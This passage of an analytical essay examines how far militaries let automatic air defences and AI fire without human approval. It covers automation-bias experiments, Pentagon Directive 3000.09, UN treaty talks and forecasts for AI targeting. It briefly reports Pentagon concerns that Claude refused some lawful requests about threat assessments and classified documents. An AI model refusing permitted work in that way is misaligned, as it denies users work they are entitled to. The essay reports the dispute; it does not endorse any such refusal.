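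The experiment supports the claim that officers with better displays notice important tracks sooner and defend the ship more promptly. It is much weaker evidence that they would avoid shooting down an airliner. The officers rated the list of evidence highly for helping them avoid shooting friendly or neutral aircraft, but the published measures include no count of mistaken shots. Morrison and colleagues suggest that officers with a clearer picture may have been right to hold off on provocative steps such as warnings. This remains a guess, because they had predicted that the new displays would delay such steps, but the number of warnings did not change.

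### Cadets and students judge an AI's advice

The most recent experiment on a military group involved 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

The civilians came from a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. In that larger sample, people who knew least about AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

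Both groups saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

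When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, civilians switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The 95% confidence intervals, 15.0–21.3% and 4.4–12.1%, do not overlap. The paper's headline figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, are lower because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, though they say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They correctly identified 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with an answer. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores,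 but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in sex, knowledge of AI and the year they took part.

The West Point experiment also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in about 45% of trials against 9% or less. This comparison is doubtful because the paper seems to count some agreements as rejections. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number expected if it included every easier picture with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 pictures × 44% ≈ 519). About half of that advice, or 258 cases, was correct, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections because the cadet did not change the answer. But a cadet who had already given the right answer had no reason to change it. If the cadets' first answers were right at least half the time, most of those 229 "rejections" were agreements.

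The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, which it would be if the descriptions were true. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were trusting a description that had no bearing on accuracy. Patriot crews in 2003 had also learned to trust their system, and they had no easy way to check whether that trust was justified.

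The experiment is a better test of systems that need a person's consent to fire than of systems that fire unless someone stops them. Participants made their own judgement before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's label first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger when a weapon fires by default.

No published experiment appears to have tested how officers supervise a language model that advises them on whether to fire. A fluent written justification could make a wrong recommendation more persuasive than a symbol on a screen would, or it could reveal an assumption that an officer can challenge. The aircraft recognition task cannot show which would happen, because its adviser gave answers without explaining them.

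### Whether training, adjustable automation or forced checks restore control

Hawley's project used a demanding standard for control, which required soldiers to make the final decisions rather than agree uncritically with the machine.

Training seems to help if it teaches judgement. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith report that performance under stress improved in earlier TADMUS experiments, mostly with teams of three or five. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the new displays and training with eight that had neither. The training would take about five and a half hours and cover decision making and teamwork, with sessions in which teams replayed a scenario and criticised their own performance. Four teams had finished by June 1999, but the paper gives no results from this comparison.

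Johnston and colleagues found it hard to get expert observers to agree on how well a team had performed, and had to redesign the scoring and retrain the observers. If experts watching a recording cannot easily agree on whether a decision was good, a commander is unlikely to know from an ordinary exercise whether a crew is ready to supervise an automatic weapon.

The wrong kind of practice can make crews worse. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" to describe crews who become so good at routines that they think they are ready for combat, but cannot depart from a routine when it no longer fits the situation. More of the drills that Patriot crews did before 2003 would probably have increased their trust in the system without improving their judgement of it.

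The evidence for adjustable automation is more indirect. Cummings and Guerlain analysed the decisions of people who control the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to find which steps a computer could take over, and considered it equally important that they had found steps designers should not automate. In the TADMUS tests, captains and tactical action officers asked for a way to override the computer's ranking of tracks and its threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues think they asked for this because officers reach intermediate conclusions, such as how urgent a track is, and use them to interpret the next piece of evidence. An operator who can only approve or veto the final shot cannot correct an error at the step where it arose. However, the officers' requests do not prove that they would use these controls well in combat.

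Checks that require a person to respond have a poor record when the person can do so without thinking. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts and to suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond. The American road safety regulator opened a new investigation the following April. In their study of Aegis and Patriot, Kahn and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that it was still unclear whether the changes worked.

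A check is more useful if the operator needs separate evidence to pass it. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The TADMUS list of evidence and assumptions supports this kind of verification. On Patriot, a "Confirm missile?" prompt would add little, but requiring the operator to compare the track's speed and height with an aircraft's might have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew would have had to make that comparison within the minute or so they had to decide whether to fire.

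### When approval is too slow

Careful human approval can leave a ship undefended against a large attack. Suppose a subsonic missile appears over the horizon every five seconds, and each takes 84 seconds to reach the ship. If an officer approves firing at them one at a time, and each decision takes the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues allowed, the first approval comes 15 seconds after the radar detects the missile, and the delay grows by 10 seconds with each new missile. Approval for the fourth comes 45 seconds after detection, and for the eighth after 85 seconds, when it has already hit.

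This calculation supports Hawley's warning that operators who supervise the system too closely during a mass attack limit its performance, but it is not an experimental result. The TADMUS scenarios were crowded but simulated peacekeeping, and the survey participants judged one aircraft at a time, so neither study tested a mass attack.

Automatic mode gives the officer no more time to think. If examining each track takes 15 seconds, the officer can still review only four of the 12 missiles that appear in a minute, and the system fires at the other eight without review. The officer could approve the whole group at once, but that is close to granting standing authority.

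The officer could keep up if the system referred only two doubtful tracks a minute, a kind of selective review that Patriot lacked. But this would depend on the system correctly identifying which tracks were doubtful. The false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown looked unusually credible, so such a system might not have referred it.

### From the laboratory to a crew under fire

These experiments are better guides to the kinds of mistake people make than to how often crews will make them. In the survey experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than any weapon a military would use. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people would rely even more on a machine that was nearly always right, so the cadets' 8.3% may understate the problem. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, too short for boredom to matter much, and no participant thought a wrong answer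 would kill anyone.

Fear could make a crew more or less likely to act on what the computer reports. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming at its radar has a strong reason to accept the computer's warning. On Vincennes, fear seems to have led the crew to misread correct data. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner. That label fits poorly if the crew misread the data, because distrusting a machine and misreading its display need different remedies.

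The TADMUS experiment applies best to real operations because it tested teams of experienced officers on realistic tasks. But the officers knew they were being tested and expected something to happen. Real crews may watch for weeks before the first attack, and the dangerous error may occur when little is happening.

In its review of Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army could turn such exercises into the missing experiment by randomly assigning crews to semi-automatic or automatic mode and inserting a false track during a long watch. If crews stopped 90% of false shots in one mode and 70% in the other, about 60 false tracks in each mode would usually be enough to detect the difference. But each crew could face only one or two before it began to expect them, so the Army would need dozens of crews for each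 mode.

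## What policy texts and treaty talks permit

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each shot. The Department of Defense issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and revised it under the same title (2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first version, annotated the second in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Both versions call for weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". An Aegis captain could arguably exercise that judgment by approving a careful doctrine statement in the morning and letting the ship fire automatically under it that night.

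### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

Under the 2023 version of the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. If its design also lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis under Auto-Special all fit this description. The 2012 version called such weapons "human-supervised", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change matters little, because the new version defines an operator as a person.

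Under Pentagon policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In 2023 the Pentagon defined that phrase to include a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft. An Aegis doctrine statement describes a kind of track, so when the ship fires on a track that matches, the ship has selected the target in the Pentagon's sense, even though the crew wrote the description. The British government took the opposite view of the Phalanx gun in 2018, so British and American officials could agree on how the gun works and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

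The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Phalanx gun may have under two seconds to stop a fast missile, so a gun can have an override that no operator could use in time. Such a gun may not meet the definition, but the Pentagon sets no minimum time for supervision that would settle the question.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

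Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before they are fielded. Weapons like Phalanx are exempt. In 2012 the exemption covered supervised weapons used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" against crewed bases, ships and vehicles. A time-critical attack leaves little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more weapons than the defence can handle one at a time.

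The Pentagon kept and widened this exemption in 2023. The weapon no longer has to be aboard the ship it defends, as long as a network connects the two. A new clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. That clause omits the words "local", "time-critical" and "saturation", so as written it covers a slow attack by a single drone. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

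Here is how the two versions would treat some invented cases, assuming that an operator supervises each weapon and no earlier approval covers it:

| Weapon and use | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| A gun on a crewed ship fires at an incoming missile | Exempt | Exempt |
| One ship's launcher defends another crewed ship over a network | Probably needs review | Exempt |
| A gun on an uncrewed boat fires at a lone attacking drone | Needs review | Exempt |
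| A gun at a base selects people approaching the fence | Needs review | Needs review |
| A drone searches enemy territory for tanks | Needs review | Needs review |

Pentagon policy allows senior officials to approve weapons that select people as targets. The 2012 and 2023 versions both exempt some other weapons from needing this approval. The 2012 version explicitly excludes weapons that target people from the exemption, and the 2023 version does so by limiting it to "materiel" targets, meaning military equipment.

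Neither wording protects people inside targeted equipment. A crewed aircraft is materiel, so the limit on human targets would not have protected the airmen whom Patriot killed in 2003. Both shootdowns would count as "unintended engagements", a category that includes shots a crew approves by mistake. In its 2023 directive, the Pentagon said it aimed to reduce these to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and that this does not mean never firing. That is reasonable, since a defence that never fires is useless, but the directive does not specify how many friendly aircraft losses are acceptable.

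Senior officials must review other autonomous weapons, but the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on how its software makes decisions. If engineers replaced Phalanx's written rules with a learned model, the gun would still be exempt as long as it defended crewed ships against missiles under supervision. Lawyers would have to review the new version, and testers would have to confirm that the AI was robust and that engineers could quickly reprogram it.

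Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, urged policymakers to look beyond how autonomous a system is at a congressional hearing covered in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). He said they should also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions would distinguish the old Phalanx from one that uses machine learning, whereas the exemption treats them alike.

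In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 version of the directive stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review, and the 2023 version omits that statement. The omission probably changes less than it seems to, because another part of the directive still requires each service to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not cover that part.

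Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon applies its rules on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days and to give the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The provision would allow a classified annex, so the public might still learn little.

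### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year afterwards. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. But the 2012 version already required the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or certify it as current within five years, so the main change is the faster pace.

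The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to be public, and Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive on 16 September, so the 2023 version remains the best available guide to American policy.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions. CSIS wants to go further and treat the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

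CSIS's proposal addresses a gap in the directive. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover separate software that only recommends targets, even if an operator accepts every recommendation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers at the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had such a button, but they still did not recognise the aircraft.

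In April 2026, the Pentagon also approved a revision to its doctrine on targeting, the procedures for deciding what to attack. The revision, quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* from Bloomberg's reporting, describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

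These passages suggest that military planners are considering, for targeting in general, an arrangement that the United States has so far used mostly to stop incoming weapons. The passages are about the future and do not authorise anyone to fire.

Officials have described the existing policy as stricter than it is. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited the directive as evidence that an operator "has always been in the loop". Neither version of the directive contains the phrase "in the loop", and both allow some weapons to choose and engage targets with no further human input. The official may have counted anyone who can stop the weapon as in the loop. Another official told Bloomberg that the department's "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That could be true if the official did not regard Patriot's written rules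 as AI, but then the statement would not apply to automatic firing modes.

### What commanders authorise

A weapon that has passed every review still cannot fire until a commander allows it. The 2023 directive requires regional commanders to follow the rules of engagement and keep each weapon within its approved or exempt uses, but it does not require them to turn on automatic mode. The Air Force could withdraw the Patriot batteries' authority in 2003 without changing the system's design, and the captain of USS Stark could leave his gun out of automatic mode even though it had one.

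The Pentagon drew the same distinction in September 2026, when Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The department said the rules on operational use were unchanged. But the memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which could make them more willing to fire under the same rules.

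Practice can also be looser than policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials about ten AI weapons and tools, out of the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks with using their project in operations.

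Ten projects are too few to support a general rate, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are more worrying. The division that helps teach these principles was authorised to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled by February 2026.

### Whether decades of use lowered the standard

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence had shaped ideas of acceptable human control before diplomats took up the question. Their report, published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, draws on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems with automated or autonomous features. They also cite a survey of autonomy in weapons by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who estimated that 89 states, nearly half the members of the United Nations, operate air defence systems.

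Neither figure shows how many states let a machine fire without approval. The 28 systems automate different things, and some of the 89 states may own systems with no automatic mode, or have one and never use it. The Phalanx gun gives a firmer minimum number of states with an automatic mode, since it has one and 22 navies had the gun by 2007.

The argument is that each step in automating air defence leaves the operator with less to do and less information of their own. Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describes the result as an incremental loss of meaningful human control in specific situations. If few governments object, an operator with a few seconds to veto a shot comes to look like an ordinary example of human control, and diplomats who later ask how much control is enough start from that example.

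The dates fit this account. Phalanx entered service more than thirty years before the UN talks on autonomous weapons began, and the Pentagon had already written its exemption in 2012. The claim that a human has "always been in the loop" also fits. If officials now use that phrase for someone who can only watch and object, the meaning of human control has shifted in the way Bode and Watts describe.

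Defenders of these systems can reply that governments accept automatic fire as a limited exception because the weapons are defensive, a person supervises them, and they fire at objects when time is short. The American exemption states those limits and requires senior officials to review other autonomous weapons. Decades of experience with Phalanx would then justify more weapons like Phalanx, but not a drone that searches for tanks.

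If that reply is right, we would expect the limits to stay roughly where they are. But in 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to networked defence and to uncrewed vehicles, and the 2026 doctrine contemplates AI starting actions in targeting more generally. This is fairly good evidence that the exception is growing in the United States, but weaker evidence that the old systems caused the growth. The spread of cheap drones would also encourage a wider exception, and the doctrine, as Bloomberg quotes it, cites speed and adversaries' AI, not the record of Patriot or Aegis.

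Some limits have also held. Both versions of the Pentagon's directive exclude weapons that select people as targets from the exemption. Commanders have sometimes taken authority back, as the Air Force did in 2003, which is evidence against a steady decline in human control. Bode and Watts also rely partly on well-known failures, including the Iran Air shootdown of 1988 and Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. These cases show how poor human control can be, but they don't establish what is typical.

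Their point about definitions is stronger. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, asked the British Parliament to press for a definition of autonomous weapons in line with those of key partners such as the United States, and for acknowledgement that weapons with autonomous functions are already widely used. If a government says that Phalanx does not select its targets, it can join a debate on autonomous weapons without having to explain how well its sailors control the gun.

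### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments debate autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Their Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

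António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. A month earlier, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to back a call for negotiations. No state has a veto in such a committee, and at least 35 of the 163 are outside the convention, which has only 128 parties.

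Neither account of the outcome mentions exempting or banning existing air defences. Neither account connects air defence with the three military powers' opposition, so the result cannot show whether they were protecting weapons like Patriot.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Phalanx and Patriot aim at objects, so the ban on targeting people would probably not cover them, although their mistakes can kill the people inside an aircraft.

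The scope of the first ban would depend on what "unpredictable" means. If it refers to how the software responds to a given input, systems with fixed rules would be allowed, but many that use machine learning might not be. If it refers to what the weapon will hit in a crowded sky, Patriot might also be banned, given its record in 2003. Governments that own older air defences have a reason to prefer the first meaning, because it would leave those systems largely unaffected.

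### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to set its own limits by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use the models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

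Anthropic and the Pentagon both framed their dispute as one about reliability. Anthropic argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site PJ Media. Pentagon officials worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it, and the court record describes it refusing some requests about threat assessments and classified documents.

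Anthropic's argument is about present AI models and does not imply that a person must approve every weapon's fire. The company could consistently accept Phalanx, which follows rules that engineers wrote for a narrow task, and still refuse to let Claude control the same gun. The Pentagon's objection was partly about who holds the veto. An Aegis crew can turn the fire inhibit key back when it wants to shoot, but a commander cannot remove a restriction that the supplier has built into the model.

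Neither side mentions missile defence in the statements that PJ Media and the Associated Press report. Whether Anthropic's limit would cover a Claude-based defence for a crewed ship would depend on what the contract meant by "fully autonomous". Directive 3000.09 has no "fully autonomous" category. It would class the system as autonomous but exempt it from senior review if an operator supervised it. Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 test, whether the system was fully autonomous would depend on how much the supervisor could really do.

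Courts applying two different laws have split over the Pentagon's response. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. The reported reasoning does not settle whether current AI is reliable enough to fire without approval.

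Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the September ruling "completely validates the Department's position". Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and was considering further review. As of that ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

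## What the precedents predict about wider delegation to AI

The history of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx supports two opposite forecasts. According to the speed argument, militaries let a machine fire once people are too slow to approve each shot, so faster warfare will spread automatic fire to more weapons. According to the conditions argument, militaries never allowed automatic fire just because time was short. They also wanted a defensive purpose, a recognisable kind of target and other safeguards. Most uses of force don't meet these conditions, so on this view automatic fire will not spread far.

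### Speed against conditions

The speed argument is more persuasive if it includes the number of targets as well as the time available. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to arrive from 10 kilometres away. An officer who needs 15 seconds for each decision can approve 13 shots in that time. If 50 drones arrive together, the officer needs 12.5 minutes to approve a shot at each. An enemy that sends enough slow, cheap weapons can therefore leave the officer too little time to approve every shot.

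Rivalry adds to the pressure to automate, because a defence that fires automatically can beat a larger attack, which gives the attacker a reason to send an even larger one. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the planned American missile shield Golden Dome, expects operators to go "further and further towards automation" as a fight speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Major General Mark Piper, of the command that defends North American airspace, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Bode and Watts add that none of this requires a public decision, because a norm about the operator's role can take hold without any policymaker stating it.

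People who favour the conditions argument can answer that air defence is unusual because the target comes to the weapon and the defenders may die if nobody fires. An officer who plans to bomb a bridge chooses the hour, can study the bridge for days and usually loses little by waiting ten more minutes. Faster computers do not change these conditions. The conditions argument therefore predicts that faster missiles will lead to more automatic missile defence but not to automatic bombing.

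The two forecasts differ only for weapons that leave no time for approval but fail some other condition, and there are few clear examples. The Army's rule that Patriot crews must engage aircraft manually is consistent with both, because aircraft are often friendly and leave more time. Anti-radiation missiles are a better test, because they leave little time and the Tornado shootdown showed that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for one. According to the Army manual that Brookings describes, crews still typically engage them in automatic mode, which supports the speed argument. The captain of USS Stark kept his gun out of automatic mode to protect passing aircraft, although a missile could arrive within two minutes. His decision supports the conditions argument, but less strongly, because he did not expect an attack.

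### Six conditions, and how the old systems meet them

The cases suggest six conditions under which militaries have accepted standing engagement authority:

- There is no time for approval. The Navy lets Phalanx engage missiles automatically but leaves small boats, which are slower, to an operator.
- The purpose is defensive. The weapon fires at things that approach it or whatever it protects, so the enemy's own attack starts the engagement.
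- The target class is narrow. Safeguard, from which Patriot's designers took their automatic logic, worked at heights where little resembled a warhead.
- The area and duration are limited. The guns on USS Missouri had an effective range of about a mile, and her crew kept them in stand-by until an attack.
- The rules are fixed. An officer can read an Aegis doctrine statement before activating it.
- The off switch is usable. An Aegis crew can turn a key, and the Air Force took Patriot's authority away with an order.

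The scores below are judgements, and some depend on how a particular crew uses the weapon.

| Condition | Phalanx | Auto-Special | Patriot against ballistic missiles | Patriot against aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time for approval | Met | Met for fast, low missiles | Partly: minutes, but many missiles at once | Usually not met |
| Defensive purpose | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Narrow target class | Partly: it judges only movement | Partly: depends on the crew's rule | Partly: false tracks | Not met |
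| Limited area and duration | Met if used only during attacks | Partly: wide area, but the crew can restrict it | Partly: wide area, sometimes for weeks | Partly: the same |
| Fixed rules | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Usable off switch | Partly: good before firing, poor during it | Partly: the same | Partly: the mode is all-or-nothing | Partly: more time to abort |

Patriot against aircraft does worst, and it is the only one of the four for which the Army now rules out automatic fire. This only weakly supports the conditions argument, because the conditions come from the same cases they are supposed to explain.

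A more serious problem is that all four uses are defensive, follow fixed rules and have some kind of off switch. Because these conditions never vary, nobody can tell whether militaries insist on them or have never had a reason to do without them. So the old systems provide evidence about time, target class and area, but hardly any about the conditions that AI is most likely to change.

Israel's Harpy, an offensive weapon, helps to fill the gap. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes it as a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives on any it finds without asking a person for approval. Nothing is attacking the Harpy, and it could often wait for a decision, but its target class is very narrow because few things other than an air defence radar emit the signals it looks for. At least one military has therefore accepted automatic fire without a defensive purpose when the target was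 easy enough to recognise.

Harpy also suggests that the condition about time is too narrow. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval, however much time is available. Distance and jamming can therefore lead commanders to use automatic fire, as speed does, and they affect attacking weapons at least as much as defensive ones.

### Scoring the current programmes

Four American programmes offer a fairer test, because the conditions do not come from them. None has a published record of firing without approval.

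| Condition | Counter-drone defence | Golden Dome interceptors in orbit | Networked Army fire control | AI in battle management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time for approval | Met against large groups | Met in a large attack | Depends on the target | Rarely met |
| Defensive purpose | Met | Met | Met for air defence, not for artillery | Often not met |
| Narrow target class | Partly abroad, poorly at home | Partly: satellite launches look similar | Depends on the weapon | Not met |
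| Limited area and duration | Small area, but no clear end | Not met | Wide area | Not met |
| Fixed rules | Varies between systems | Doubtful | Unclear | Not met |
| Usable off switch | Met | Doubtful during an attack | Unclear | Partly |

#### Drones over bases

Automatic fire is most likely to spread next to counter-drone defence, which resembles C-RAM and where a mistake can do less harm than shooting down a crewed aircraft. In January 2024 an attack drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and that nobody fired an interceptor. A gun that fired at both drones might have destroyed the friendly one and saved the three soldiers. The case for automatic fire is weaker if helicopters use the same approach path, or if the gun cannot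 distinguish a drone from a light aircraft.

Over domestic territory, it is much less clear which aircraft count as targets. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose. An automatic gun could not have established it either, and it would have been firing over a town.

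So far the Pentagon has made it easier to get counter-drone weapons without formally changing who may fire them. Under a September 2026 policy, described in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St Kitts Nevis Observer), an official who refuses a request must document the reasons, and the applicant goes to Hegseth's office if nobody has acted within 30 days. In November Hegseth told officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Safety and legal reviews remain, but these instructions give a nervous official a reason to approve requests.

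The task force in charge may want broader authority too. Its spokesman said that troops needed suitable "permissions" as well as hardware (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He did not say whether he meant permission to fire automatically.

#### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome would connect Patriot, Aegis and other defences into one system and might add interceptors in orbit. Twelve companies are building prototype orbital interceptors, which the Space Force hopes to demonstrate by 2028. Guetlein told Defense Daily that AI would combine the sensor data and help choose the best interceptor for each threat. Operators would decide how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated".

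An interceptor in orbit may have to hit a missile while the missile's engines are still burning. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 to confirm the launch and the interceptor needs 120 to reach the missile. That leaves 15 seconds, the time Prengaman and colleagues allowed for one human decision. If hundreds of missiles were launched, nobody could approve each shot, so the condition about time is clearly met.

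The other conditions are harder to meet. The world launches roughly 300 rockets into orbit each year, and from above an ascending satellite launcher looks somewhat like a missile. If the software mistook one launch in 10,000 for an attack, it would do so about once every 33 years, and a single mistake could destroy a nuclear power's rocket. Guetlein says the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. Operators would increase the automation in a crisis, when such a mistake would be most likely to start a war.

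#### Army networks and autonomous fires

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System lets a launcher fire using another unit's radar. A false track could therefore reach many more launchers than it did near Karbala and cause harm over a wider area, even if each launcher keeps its old settings.

The Army also plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. "Fires" is the military term for artillery, rockets and missiles. The phrase could mean a launcher that selects its own targets, which would be a major extension of automatic fire, or one that merely drives itself to a firing position and waits for an order.

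#### Software that recommends targets

AI in battle management meets the fewest conditions, and officially it has no authority to fire. NDTV reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting, and promised to keep human judgement at the centre of each targeting decision. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine warns officers against relying too heavily on AI output.

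AI can also make targeting safer without being authorised to attack. Some targeting experts quoted in the same article suggest automatically checking proposed targets against public maps, which could alert an officer that a supposed barracks is a school. If the software can only stop or question a strike, its mistakes leave a real target standing, which is usually less harmful than hitting the wrong building. But this power could be dangerous in air defence, where wrongly stopping a shot can kill the people under attack.

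### Forty years without general offensive authority

Sceptics of the speed argument have a strong historical point. Since Phalanx entered service in 1980, no country is known to have given machines general authority to attack whatever they judge to be an enemy. This still appears to be true of the United States in December 2026. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and the "completely autonomous systems" contemplated in doctrine are a future possibility.

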